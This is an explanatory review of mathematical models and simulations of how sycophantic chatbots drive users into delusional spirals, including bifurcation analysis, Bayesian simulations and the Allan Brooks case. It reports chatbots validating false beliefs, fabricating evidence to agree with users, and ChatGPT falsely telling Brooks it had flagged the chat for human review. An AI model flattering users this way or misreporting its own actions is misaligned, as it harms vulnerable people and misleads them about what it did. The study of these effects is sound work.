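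Ghosh and colleagues plot the pitchfork for r = 0.5, where the threshold is g = 1. The paper doesn't list the settled convictions, but they follow from its equation. The user settles at 0.76 (68 percent) when g = 1.1, at 1.62 (84 percent) when g = 1.5, and at 2.18 (90 percent) when g = 2. Conviction then rises much more slowly with g, because the restoring pull grows exponentially with x while the gain grows only in proportion to it. To hold a user at 99 percent, g would have to be almost eleven times the threshold. A user with small r reaches that ratio easily, so in this model near-certain believers are mostly people whose views are slow to relax.

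### Unequal rates

Few users are exactly balanced between two views, and any imbalance splits the pitchfork. *Control of Agreement and Disagreement Cascades with Distributed Inputs* (2021) analyses the effect of a bias in the network models as an "unfolding" of the pitchfork. One side of the fork continues smoothly from the user's original view. The opposite view appears only at a higher gain, when a stable and an unstable fixed point emerge together in a saddle-node bifurcation.

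To find it, one looks for the turning points of dx/dt, where its slope g − r₂eˣ − r₁e⁻ˣ is zero. Multiplying by eˣ gives a quadratic equation in eˣ with the solutions

eˣ = (g ± s)/2r₂, where s = √(g² − 4r₁r₂).

Two separate turning points exist only if g is greater than 2√(r₁r₂), which is a necessary condition for two stable views. It isn't sufficient, because dx/dt must also be negative at the lower turning point, x₋, and positive at the upper one, x₊. At those points r₂eˣ − r₁e⁻ˣ equals −s and +s respectively, so the conditions reduce to

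gx₋ + s < r₂ − r₁ < gx₊ − s.

The saddle-node bifurcation occurs where one of the two inequalities becomes an equality. Ghosh and colleagues write the upper turning point more compactly in their July follow-up, *Teacher Knows It Best*. Without social contacts, it is x₊ = arccosh(g/(2√(r₁r₂))) − ½ln(r₂/r₁).

An example worked out from these conditions shows that a slight lean towards reality can raise the gain needed for a stable false belief by about two thirds. Suppose r₁ is 0.4 and r₂ is 0.6, so that the user would settle at a conviction of 40 percent without a chatbot. The necessary condition requires g to exceed 0.98, but a stable delusional state first appears at g = 1.68, at a conviction of 72 percent. For a balanced user with the same total rate, the threshold is g = 1.

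At g = 2 this user has three fixed points, at 7, 61 and 84 percent. The middle one is unstable and separates the basins of attraction of the other two. He ends up at 7 percent if he starts the conversation at 60, but at 84 if he starts at 62. Only his starting belief differs between the two cases, but someone who compared only the final beliefs would probably conclude that both the users and the chatbots were very different.

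### The landscape and its memory

Ghosh and colleagues also picture the model as a landscape, V(x), whose downhill slope gives the direction and speed of change. Conviction rolls downhill like a ball in thick syrup and stops at the bottom without overshooting. Stable beliefs are the bottoms of valleys, and the unstable point between them is the top of a ridge. For equal rates of 0.5, V(x) = cosh(x) − gx²/2, where cosh(x) is (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. This landscape has a single valley, at neutral, when g is below 1. As g rises above 1, the floor of that valley becomes a ridge and a new valley forms on each side.

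Higher gain moves the valleys apart, but its main effect is to make them deeper. By this formula, the ridge is 0.34 above the valley floors at g = 1.5 and 1.27 above them at g = 2. If random disturbances shift the user's conviction, the long-run probability of finding him at a given conviction falls exponentially with the height of the landscape there. With disturbances that are neutral on average and as strong as in some of the paper's examples, he is about 16 times as likely to be at the bottom of a valley as at the undecided point when g = 1.5, and about 26,000 times as likely when g = 2. The increase in gain therefore makes a change of mind far rarer, although it raises settled conviction only from 84 to 90 percent.

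The paper's printed formula for the landscape omits a term, (r₂ − r₁)x, which the later formula for the long-run distribution includes. The term is zero when the rates are equal, but when they differ, omitting it can give the wrong number of stable states. With r₁ = 0.6, r₂ = 0.4 and g = 1.5, the equation for dx/dt has only one stable state, the delusional one, but the printed landscape has two valleys, which wrongly suggests that the user could still settle on the objective view.

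When a system has two stable states, the one it settles in depends on its history as well as on present conditions. Physicists call this hysteresis. At g = 2, the earlier user with rates of 0.4 and 0.6 starts in the stable state at 7 percent. If weeks of bad sleep gradually raise r₁ and lower r₂ by the same amount, his conviction rises slowly to 26 percent as r₁ approaches 0.66. At that point the lower stable state disappears and his conviction climbs to 95 percent. When he sleeps properly again and r₁ returns to 0.4, his conviction falls only to 84 percent. The belief collapses if r₁ drops below 0.34, which is lower than its original value.

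Changing the chatbot gives a more hopeful result. If its developer gradually makes it less sycophantic while this user is at 84 percent, his conviction slides to 72 percent as g falls to 1.68, then drops sharply to about 9 percent. The belief doesn't return if the developer restores the old chatbot. For a perfectly balanced user, the effect would be temporary. He returns to 50 percent when g is below 1, but takes a side again, at random, when g rises.

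### How much rests on the user's relaxation

Ghosh and colleagues assume a linear chatbot to keep the model tractable, but Dubois and colleagues' flattening scores are evidence against that assumption. In the symmetrical case, replacing gx with g·tanh(x) leaves the threshold at g = 2r, but the settled conviction now satisfies cosh(x) = g/(2r). With r = 0.5, the user settles at 72 percent instead of 84 percent when g is 1.5, and at 79 percent instead of 90 percent when g is 2. Reaching 99 percent would take a gain of about 50 times the threshold. The model still has a pitchfork bifurcation after this change, but its account of very strong conviction looks much weaker.

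With the linear chatbot, the ceiling comes entirely from the restoring term, so it matters whether people have one. Veliz-Cuba, Kilpatrick and Josić (2015), in *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments*, derived the same expression for an ideal observer of a world that switches between two states at rates r₁ and r₂. The observer should discount old evidence because it may describe a state that has since changed. This discounting makes belief saturate, as *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (2018) explains. If the world never switches, both rates are zero and the restoring term disappears.

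That is awkward for a theory of delusions, because most of the claims in question, such as the claim that lottery numbers follow a cycle, don't switch between true and false. A user who reasoned ideally about such a claim would have r = 0, and then any positive g would make conviction grow exponentially. A stable false belief in this model therefore requires a user who treats a fixed fact as if it might have changed, or who forgets.

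People discount evidence in roughly this way when the facts do change. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, asked volunteers which of two triangles was the source of a star, while the source switched with a probability that varied between blocks from 5 to 95 percent. The switching rates that best explained the volunteers' choices correlated at 0.72 with the true rates. The ideal rule also described their choices better than a constant leak without a ceiling, or a ceiling without a leak. In the step-by-step version of the rule, the expected switching rate sets both the leak and the ceiling. A person who expects a 10 percent chance of a switch at each step keeps about 80 percent of a weak conviction, and never carries more than 90 percent certainty into the next step.

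These tasks last seconds or minutes and participants' self-respect doesn't depend on the outcome, so they support the form of the restoring term without supplying a value for r in a conversation. They do suggest that r may differ between people. Murphy, Krkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal*, gave a similar task to 90 volunteers from the general population. Those most prone to psychosis updated less flexibly and gave less weight to evidence that arrived late. If this reflects a smaller r, the threshold 2r is lower for them, and a mildly sycophantic chatbot could cross it. A smaller r would also mean high persistence (a large a), whereas bidirectional belief amplification seems to imply a small a for people with psychosis.

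Ghosh and colleagues fit none of their parameters to data. The rates and gains in their figures are illustrative, and g is not in units that can be measured from a transcript. They propose a practical test in which the user opens several separate conversations from a state of confusion, leans slightly in a different direction in each, and sees whether the chatbot produces conflicting evidence. This test would detect an echo of any positive strength, so it cannot show whether g exceeds 2r. That also depends on how the user responds to flattery and how quickly his convictions relax, which conversations with the chatbot alone cannot reveal.

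## Outside input: evidence, other people and time away from the chatbot

The bookkeeper's daughter can show him every week how random numbers produce apparent patterns. He can also make a habit of sleeping on his ideas. These change different terms of the model, though either might be called damping. Her demonstrations are a steady push that makes the outside input u negative. His habit adds a leak by lowering his persistence a, so whatever he believes fades faster.

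### A push and a leak

In the model with bounded replies, every fixed point satisfies x = L·tanh(x) + u/(1 − a). With L at 1.44 and no outside input, the stable states are at 77 and 23 percent. On a graph of the right-hand side against x, a negative u lowers the whole curve. The crossing at 77 percent then moves down and the unstable crossing moves up, until they meet where the curve only touches the 45-degree line. Its slope there is 1:

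L(1 − tanh²(x)) = 1, so tanh(x) = √(1 − 1/L).

For L = 1.44 this gives tanh(x) = 0.553 and x = 0.622, or 65 percent. The fixed-point equation then supplies the critical push:

u/(1 − a) = 0.622 − 1.44 × 0.553 = −0.174.

When a is 0.5, the critical push is −0.087 log-odds a turn. Any stronger push eliminates the false belief, and the user's confidence in it falls to about 19 percent or lower. A weaker push lowers his confidence only slightly. At −0.05 a turn, it settles at 73 percent, then returns to 77 percent when the push stops. Stronger loops resist much more. At L = 2, the critical value of u/(1 − a) is −0.533, three times as large as in this case.

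A leak lowers the loop gain L. If a falls from 0.5 to below 0.28, L drops below 1 and the two stable states merge into a single neutral one. The user's belief then settles at 50 percent, so a leak would erase a well-founded doubt as readily as a false belief. The effect lasts only as long as the leak, whereas a user pushed into disbelief stays there after the push ends.

### Pushes that pass

A single article or conversation with another person has a temporary effect, which changes the outcome only if it moves the user into the other basin of attraction. The boundary depends on both his conviction and the chatbot's validation. In the worked example (a and d at 0.5, b and c at 0.6), validation has settled at 1.0 by the time the user's conviction reaches 77 percent. If an article lowers his conviction but he continues the same conversation with the chatbot, the next replies pull him back up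 unless he has fallen below 23 percent, a drop of 2.4 log-odds. Below that point, the loop carries him the rest of the way down. If he also starts a new chatbot conversation, which resets validation (y) to zero, he only has to fall below 50 percent.

Duration matters in the same way. A push of −0.3 a turn lowers this user's belief to 49 percent after nine turns. If the push stops then, his belief returns to 77 percent, because the chatbot's earlier validation still affects him. If it lasts a tenth turn, he ends up in disbelief.

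Real debunking messages shift beliefs by less than that. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), an AI system argued against conspiracy theories that participants had described in their own words. One tailored message lowered strong beliefs by about 10 points, from about 81 on a 100-point scale. If the ratings are probabilities, that is a drop of about 0.55 log-odds, which would take the user in the example from 77 to 66 percent before his belief returned to its earlier level. The only change that substantially weakened the effect was telling the AI to argue without facts and evidence, so the message worked mainly by providing evidence rather than company.

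Even though no agreeable chatbot was rebuilding the belief after those experiments, it is uncertain how far the benefit extends. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested similar conversations within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. The conversations lowered belief by about 7 points relative to an unrelated conversation, more than a static list of facts did. About a month after the Kirk experiment, people assigned to the debunking conversation were no less likely to believe conspiracy theories about a new attack, though they scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs.

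### Time away

A break from the chatbot lets conviction leak away but doesn't push the user toward disbelief. In the example, his conviction halves with every missed turn, but his belief never drops below 50 percent, so it grows back when he returns. A weak push against the belief during the break can prevent this if he doesn't return to the old conversation. Suppose he is at 73 percent under a steady push of −0.05 a turn. Two missed turns take him to 54 percent. If he then starts a new conversation, the loop carries him down to 20 percent. If he reopens the old one, he climbs back to 73 percent however long he was away, because its text doesn't fade during the break.

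*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that older text in a conversation affects a chatbot's replies. The study replayed real conversation histories from 18 users who had reported delusions and psychological harm, and recorded how current models answered. Each additional 100 messages of history raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points, even after adjusting for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. With 350 extra messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. Starting a fresh conversation therefore lowers validation but doesn't remove it. If it reduced d to zero in the example and changed nothing else, L would halve to 0.72.

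Clinicians have used such resets, but always with other measures. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with psychosis whose chatbot had encouraged him to skip his medication. He and his clinicians agreed that he would delete the chat history, switch off the chatbot's memory, use it only for brief supervised tasks and join an in-person group. His conviction weakened over about three months. The plan reduced both d and the number of exchanges while adding a push from other people, and he was also receiving a long-acting antipsychotic, so the effect of a push can't be separated from that of a leak in this case.

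The patient in Shah and Morrin (2026), *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, also improved while a hospital care plan barred him from ChatGPT. He was receiving treatment, however, and had taken several recreational drugs, which Shah and Morrin consider the more likely cause. Cheng and Song (2026), in *When the Loop Closes*, report a self-study in which physical interruption and medicated sleep ended an intense episode with a chatbot. The participant went back to the same system the next day and could not say why. The model predicts this for a leak alone, but the report is one person's account, and the participant also had a bipolar diagnosis.

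### Evidence with noise in it

Information seldom arrives steadily. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh and colleagues add the term −k(μ + ε) to their equation for dx/dt to represent material that the chatbot retrieves from the internet. The average quality of the sources is μ, the weight that the user gives them is k, and ε is random noise of strength D. A positive μ pushes x towards the objective view, so −kμ corresponds to u.

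The critical push is calculated as before from the paper's equation. For a balanced user with both rates at 0.5, it is 0.33 when the gain g is 1.5 and 0.90 when g is 2. With k at 0.5, a value from the paper's examples, source quality would have to exceed 0.65 when g is 1.5 and 1.80 when g is 2. Nobody can yet say what quality a newspaper article has on this scale.

Noise keeps conviction from ever settling for good. Its long-run probability of being at x is proportional to

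exp(−W(x)/(Dk²)), where W(x) = V(x) + kμx.

W is the earlier landscape V, tilted by the evidence. Disturbances occasionally carry the user over the ridge between the valleys. In one of the paper's simulations, 50 runs started within 0.05 of neutral. Some ended in the objective state even though the user's rates favoured the delusional one.

This means weak evidence can help in a way that the noiseless model doesn't show. With g = 2, k = 0.5, μ = 1 and D = 0.5, the push is a little over half the critical value and lowers the delusional state only from 90 to 87 percent, which would appear on a questionnaire as a drop of three points. But the push also lowers the ridge. By the standard approximation for escape over a barrier, this makes the average wait before the user crosses to the objective view about a thousand times shorter.

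However, more trust in a noisy source doesn't always help. The push grows in proportion to k, but the noise grows in proportion to k², so as long as both valleys exist, a larger k makes the user's long-run preference for the objective valley less reliable.

### Evidence picked to suit the user

All of this assumes that the evidence doesn't depend on what the user already thinks. Ghosh and colleagues also consider a chatbot that cites only genuine material but selects whatever supports the user's view. They represent this selection by making μ proportional to −x, say μ = −βx. The evidence term then becomes +kβx, which has the same form as the echo, and the gain rises from g to g + kβ. For a balanced user with g = 0.8, doubts and hunches both fade without this selection. Selected evidence with k = 0.5 and β = 1 raises the gain to 1.3, above the threshold of 1. He can then settle at 78 percent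 even though everything the chatbot cites is genuine.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* explains that examples chosen to fit the user's hypothesis carry no new information about reality. Such examples therefore deserve no weight. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, a truthful but selective chatbot can still cause spirals.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking that the sources are authentic, but this seems too weak a remedy. Sources chosen for their conclusions can still be authentic, and a user who verified them would probably raise k. He needs a source that neither he nor the chatbot chose for its conclusion.

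### Friends and teachers

Other people could be such a source. In *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh and colleagues place many chatbot users in a social network where each drifts towards the views of his contacts. A few informed people, the "teachers", ignore this pressure and move towards reality at a constant speed v. The average conviction m of everyone else follows

dm/dt = (g − q)m + R(m) − kμ + qT,

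where R is the restoring term from the earlier model and T is the teachers' conviction. The quantity q is the strength of conformity multiplied by the average number of ties and by the share of ties that lead to teachers. A tie to a teacher is thus a leak and a push at once, since it subtracts from the gain and also pulls m towards T. Ties among ordinary members cancel out of the average, so friends who share a belief offer no resistance to it.

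A small number of teachers has more effect when placed at hubs, the best-connected positions. By the paper's formula, the best-connected 1 percent of people in a typical hub-dominated network hold 10 percent of the ties.

The tipping time is when the growing push eliminates the group's delusional state. It equals the extra push that the group can withstand, divided by qv, plus the time that the teachers need to reach neutrality. Simulations agree with the formula on several kinds of network, but differ from it when conformity is weak or when the network is tightly clustered, meaning that people's friends also know one another, as is often the case in real life.

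A tipping point requires two stable states. The paper's necessary condition for this is that C = (g − q)/(2√(r₁r₂)) be at least 1. Its first set of simulations uses a gain of 1 and rates of 0.8 and 0.4, which makes C equal to 0.884 without teachers and lower with them, so there is no fold and no tipping point. By the paper's equation, the group's only stable state is at about 77 percent, because its members drift towards the delusional view twice as fast as they drift back. Teachers can still lower the average, but it would rise again if they stopped.

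Ghosh and colleagues also compare ways to use a fixed budget, defined as the teachers' share of ties multiplied by their speed. They conclude that a few fast teachers work better than many slow ones. The proof holds only if the teachers start out more deluded than the group is at its tipping point. For teachers who never believed the claim, the result reverses and more ties are better. The same simulations start the teachers on the sceptical side, at −0.5, although the text describes them as deluded at the start. A worried friend or relative has usually been sceptical all along, so the reversed result is more useful.

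### Corrections that arrive late

A friend answers what the user said yesterday. Suppose someone removes a fraction α of the user's error each turn. With no delay the error becomes (1 − α) times its old size, which shrinks for any α between 0 and 2. If the correction responds to an error that is one turn old, the rule is

next x = x − α·(previous x).

Deviations now change by a factor z per turn, where z² − z + α = 0. When α exceeds 1/4, the two solutions are complex numbers of magnitude √α, so the deviation oscillates, and it dies out only if α is below 1. When α is exactly 1, the deviation repeats the sequence 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, because the friend keeps arguing against a view that the user has already given up.

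*Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) proves the general version for groups of language models that check one another. The limit on α falls to 0.618 at a delay of two turns and to about 0.15 at ten. The paper's experiments only partly support the theory. In an exploratory analysis, errors varied more at longer delays in five of six models, but a larger study with factual questions was inconclusive about the direction of the effect.

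Few friends overcorrect this strongly. The greater danger is that the belief grows before the correction arrives. If deviations from neutral grow by 10 percent a turn, a correction that arrives one turn late works only if α is between 0.1 and 1. This range shrinks as the delay grows, and at a delay of ten turns, no proportional correction of any strength can hold the user at neutral. Someone who hears about the lottery cycle once a day may respond a hundred turns late.

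Other people may respond late, but the chatbot always replies promptly. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusional language grew much less when the chatbot's replies took account of a score of the user's current delusional language. In the model's terms, this lowers c, which weakens the loop without relying on anyone outside it.

### When contact shrinks

As users become more convinced, they may also spend less time with people who disagree. Ghosh and colleagues leave this to future work, but the turn-by-turn model can include a simple version of it. Let outside input be u = −u₀ + wx, where w is the rate of withdrawal, so that the contrary push weakens as conviction x grows. The wx term adds to ax, which raises persistence from a to a + w. With a and d at 0.5 and b and c at 0.4, L is 0.64 and the loop is stable without withdrawal. Raising w from 0 to only 0.2 increases L to 1.07, which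 makes the loop unstable.

When the chatbot's replies are bounded, a user who withdraws from friends can keep a false belief that contact with them would have prevented. When L is 1.44, contact that contributes −0.1 a turn is enough to eliminate the stable false belief. If the user has halved that contact by the time he is convinced, the remaining −0.05 leaves his belief stable at 73 percent.

It is less clear whether chatbots cause people to withdraw. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic chatbot rated their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for users of a neutral one, but they spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment, a single sycophantic conversation left people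 feeling that they had already talked the matter through enough. That could weaken the contrary push from other people even if users see them as often as before, because friends and family can't correct an idea that the user no longer brings up.

In the four-week trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the heaviest users socialised less. But participants chose how long to chat, so this may be because lonely people chatted more.

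Isolation appears to be common in severe cases. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) coded 185 reports of harm that people had sent to a support group, and found isolation in 57 percent. The figure was 84 percent in reports from relatives and other observers, whose form asked about isolation directly, and 31 percent in reports from users themselves. These are unverified accounts from people who wanted to report harm. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, so some of the isolation probably began before the chatbot use.

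### What ended Allan Brooks's spiral

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, spent 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025 talking to ChatGPT about a mathematical discovery that didn't exist. The *New York Times* analysed his transcript, and DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints its article. He asked the chatbot for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time it reassured him. Those checks felt like outside input but stayed within the feedback loop, because the same chatbot answered them. His friends were little help, since several of them got caught up in the idea too.

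At the chatbot's urging he wrote to security experts and government agencies, and almost nobody answered. The chatbot explained the silence as a sign of how serious his findings were, presenting evidence against them as support. Even so, his certainty began to weaken when no one responded, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). He then described the discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". He confronted ChatGPT, and after a long exchange it conceded.

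Gemini helped Brooks because he came to it without the history of his ChatGPT conversation, so its validation started from zero. It was not inherently wiser than ChatGPT. When the *Times* inserted Gemini and Claude into excerpts of that conversation, both replied much as ChatGPT had.

Even afterwards, Brooks had trouble getting a message out. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, found that ChatGPT told Brooks it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI, though it had no way to do so. A man named James, who still believed that he was rescuing a sentient chatbot, read the article about Brooks and recognised himself a few paragraphs in.

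The sequence of events fits the model, but one case isn't enough to estimate a parameter. Nobody recorded how sure Brooks was from day to day, and the unanswered letters, his own doubts and Gemini's verdict all affected the same belief. He may have been 95 percent sure when he consulted Gemini, or only 60 percent. The transcript would look the same whether strong outside input overcame a strong feedback loop or mild input overcame a weak one.

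## Simulations of ideal reasoners talking to an agreeable chatbot

Unlike Brooks's transcript, a simulation can record how sure the user is after every reply. Researchers can also rerun the conversation with a less agreeable chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* runs such simulations with a user who has no confirmation bias or wish to be flattered. She follows Bayes' rule, the formula for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief.

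### One round of the conversation

The user wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and in the simulations the true answer is always "safe". Each round has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random according to her current belief. If she is 70 percent sure that vaccines are safe, she says so in 70 percent of such rounds.
2. The chatbot privately collects two pieces of evidence, comparable to two headlines in that day's news. Each has a 0.6 probability of favouring the true answer and a 0.4 probability of favouring the false one.
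3. The chatbot chooses a reply. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives the reply that most strengthens the opinion she has just voiced, even if it has to invent a headline. Otherwise it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates her belief.

The chatbot validates whatever she expressed in that round and has no goal of persuading her of either answer, so any lasting movement towards one answer comes from the feedback loop.

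Chandra and colleagues start the user at 50 percent and run 100 rounds. They vary π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 10,000 conversations at each value. They count a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user is ever at least 99 percent sure of the false answer.

### Four pairings and a control

The user is either naive and takes every reply as an impartial report, or informed and knows how the chatbot works but has to infer π from its replies. The chatbot either fabricates evidence when that helps it agree with the user, or is "factual" and chooses only among true headlines.

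Naive users spiral most often when they talk to a fabricating chatbot. They almost never spiral if the chatbot is impartial (π = 0), but the rate is significantly higher at π = 0.1 and reaches one half at π = 1. Naive users spiral less often with a factual chatbot, but the rate still rises with π and is significantly above the impartial baseline at π = 0.1.

The informed user is much safer than the naive user. With a fabricating chatbot, her rate is significantly above the baseline only for π between 0.1 and 0.5, and it falls from π = 0.6 onwards. With a factual chatbot, her rate keeps rising with π and is significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2. The factual chatbot is therefore more dangerous for her than the fabricating one, which is not true for the naive user.

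Fabricated evidence could mislead people without any feedback, so Chandra and colleagues also simulated a control chatbot that invents evidence at random, regardless of what the user has said. It misled naive users too, but less often than the sycophantic chatbot at every π above zero. The two chatbots fabricate evidence equally often, but only the sycophantic one responds to the user, so this comparison is the paper's best evidence that the feedback loop itself does harm.

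### The average movement of belief

The simulations measure how often users spiral. The published settings also determine how belief moves on average. The derivation below, which is not in the paper, uses that average to connect the simulations to the earlier models.

Let x be the user's log-odds for the true answer, so that a delusion is a large negative x. An impartial source would report a favourable headline with probability 0.6 if vaccines were safe and 0.4 if they weren't. A naive user therefore multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 after a favourable reply and divides them by 1.5 after an unfavourable one. Each reply moves x up or down by ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

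Impartial replies are favourable 60 percent of the time and unfavourable 40 percent of the time, which gives an average movement of 0.2 × 0.405 towards the truth. Sycophantic replies follow her opinion. If her belief in the truth is p, she voices it with probability p and the opposite with probability 1 − p, so the average movement is 0.405(2p − 1). Since p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the factor 2p − 1 is exactly tanh(x/2). Weighting the two kinds of reply by their frequencies gives the mean drift per round:

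0.405[π·tanh(x/2) + 0.2(1 − π)].

The first term is saturating feedback without a leak, so nothing stops her conviction from growing. The second term acts like the outside input u, since the impartial replies give her information that doesn't depend on her opinion. Raising π therefore harms her both by strengthening the loop and by cutting off the only outside information she gets.

For a user who is nearly certain of the false answer, tanh(x/2) is close to −1 and the bracket becomes 0.2 − 1.2π. This is negative only if π is above 1/6. Above that value, false certainty attracts her on average once she is past a tipping point, where the two terms cancel:

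tanh(x/2) = −0.2(1 − π)/π.

The table shows the results for a naive user talking to a fabricating chatbot. Positive numbers mean movement towards the truth. The last column is for a model in which the user's belief is a random walk with steps of 0.405 and no limit on the number of rounds.

| π | Mean drift when undecided | Mean drift when sure of the false answer | Tipping point (belief in the false answer) | Chance of ever being 99% sure of it |
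|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.081 | +0.081 | none | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | +0.073 | +0.032 | none | 3% |
| 0.2 | +0.065 | −0.016 | 90% | 9% |
| 0.5 | +0.041 | −0.162 | 60% | 31% |
| 0.8 | +0.016 | −0.308 | 52.5% | 44% |
| 1 | 0 | −0.405 | 50% | 50% |

In *The Sycophancy Externality*, Konigsberg (2026) independently reran the simulation with 5,000 naive users at each setting. The results agree well with the last column, with 44.5 percent of users deluded at π = 0.8 and 50.6 percent at π = 1.

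By the same random-walk calculation, a user ends up certain of the opinion she first expresses about 74 percent of the time. After one reply she is only 60 percent sure of it, so she may well voice the other opinion next. Chandra and colleagues therefore overstate the effect when they explain the one-half at π = 1 by saying that the first opinion decides which way she goes.

### Why a little sycophancy already matters

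At π = 0.1 there is no false attractor, and even a user who is sure of the false answer drifts back towards the truth on average. Yet the simulated spiral rate is already higher than with an impartial chatbot, which is possible because individual conversations deviate from the average drift.

To reach 99 percent on the false side, a naive user needs 12 more unfavourable replies than favourable ones. If the conversation has no length limit, an impartial chatbot will produce this excess by chance with probability (0.4/0.6)¹², or about 1 in 130. At π = 0.1, the probability rises about fourfold, to 3 percent, because the average drift away from false certainty falls from 0.081 to 0.032 a round, which makes an unlucky run more likely to continue. Both probabilities are somewhat lower with only 100 rounds.

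Below 1/6, then, spirals result from bad luck that the chatbot fails to correct. Above 1/6, the chatbot pushes an unlucky user further in the same direction.

The threshold also depends on how informative honest evidence is. If each headline favours the truth with probability q, the same steps give a threshold of (2q − 1)/(2q), which is 44 percent for q = 0.9 and 2 percent for q = 0.51. Where evidence is weak or ambiguous, as with private spiritual revelations, hardly any sycophancy is needed to reach the threshold. Chandra and colleagues say that their qualitative results don't depend strongly on the settings, which they chose arbitrarily within a plausible range, but the location of this threshold does depend strongly on them.

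Real chatbots may fall on either side of the 1/6 threshold. Chandra and colleagues give an order-of-magnitude estimate of 50 to 70 percent for π in leading models, citing tests by Fanous and colleagues. Those tests used medical and mathematical questions. Batista and Griffiths report that the models tested behaved sycophantically in 58.2 percent of cases, but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 percent. The first figure is far above the threshold and the second is slightly below it. Neither measures π exactly, because a model that changes its answer after an objection may be flattering the user or correcting a real mistake.

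### A chatbot limited to true facts

The factual chatbot can validate an opinion only if one of its two headlines supports it. Suppose the user voices the false answer. Both headlines favour the truth with probability 0.6² = 0.36, and then the chatbot has to report one of them. In the other 64 percent of cases it can agree with her. The average movement is (0.36 − 0.64) × 0.405, or −0.28 × 0.405. If she voices the true answer, the chatbot can agree unless both headlines are unfavourable, which happens with probability 0.16, so the average is +0.68 × 0.405. Combining these with the impartial replies gives a drift of

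0.405[0.2 + 0.48π·tanh(x/2)].

A false attractor now exists only if 0.48π exceeds 0.2, so π must be above 5/12, or about 42 percent. Even at π = 1, a naive user has about a 15 percent chance of ever reaching false certainty, compared with 50 percent if the chatbot can fabricate. At π = 0.1, the chance is 1.3 percent instead of 0.8 percent, which again agrees with the simulated increase below the threshold.

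Much of this protection comes from the assumption that the chatbot has only two facts to choose from. With three facts, the threshold drops to 26 percent, and with five, to 19 percent. As the number of facts grows, the threshold approaches the fabricating chatbot's 1/6, or about 17 percent. A chatbot that can search the whole internet for true statements therefore has nearly as much freedom in what it tells the user as one that makes statements up, at least on questions where some true evidence points each way.

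### The user who suspects flattery

The informed user initially treats every value of π from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After each reply, she updates her beliefs about vaccines and the chatbot together.

Her caution affects only replies that agree with her. An agreeing reply could be flattery, so if she believes the sycophancy rate is π, it moves her by

ln[(0.6 + 0.4π)/(0.4 + 0.6π)].

An agreeing reply shifts the sycophancy-aware user's log-odds by the full 0.405 at π = 0, 0.134 at 0.5, 0.044 at 0.8 and 0 at 1. A disagreeing reply always shifts them by the full 0.405, because only an honest reply can disagree. Her first agreeing reply raises her belief from 50 to only 53 percent, whereas a naive user's would rise to 60. As she detects more sycophancy, b falls, which lowers the loop gain.

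A chatbot that agrees almost every time misleads an ideal reasoner least, because she soon stops listening to it. Her confidence stays near 50 percent, so she avoids delusion but learns nothing about vaccines.

Moderate sycophancy is harder to spot because a user who is wrong can get the same rate of agreement as one who is right. If π is 1/3, the chatbot agrees with a user who keeps voicing the false answer in 1/3 + 2/3 × 0.4, or 60 percent, of its replies. An impartial chatbot agrees exactly as often with a user who keeps voicing the true answer. The user could tell the two chatbots apart by voicing the opposite opinion, with which the sycophantic one would agree 73 percent of the time, but she does this less often as she becomes more certain.

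The factual chatbot's sycophancy is harder to detect. At π = 1 it agrees with an undecided user in 74 percent of replies, while the fabricating chatbot agrees every time. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is why the factual chatbot does more harm to informed users. Another likely reason is that its headlines are true and remain partly informative, so these users never have grounds to ignore them completely. When π is 0.8 or more, the control chatbot's random inventions mislead informed users more often than sycophancy does, because random errors aren't correlated with anything the user said and so are harder to detect.

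A general property of Bayesian reasoning guarantees that all of these risks to the informed user are small. If the true answer is "safe" and her model of the chatbot is correct, her odds on the false answer, averaged over many conversations, stay at their starting value of 1. If more than 1 conversation in 99 reached odds of 99 to 1, the average would exceed 1. Her spiral rate, averaged over all values of π, therefore cannot exceed about 1 percent. It can be higher at some values only if it is lower at others.

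The large rates in these simulations thus come from a user who reasons perfectly from a false assumption about her source. The phrase "even in ideal Bayesians" is also accurate for the informed user, but in most settings the effect on her is a fraction of a percent or a few percent. Chandra and colleagues argue that small increases matter when there are many users. They quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who pointed out that 0.1 percent of a billion users is a million people.

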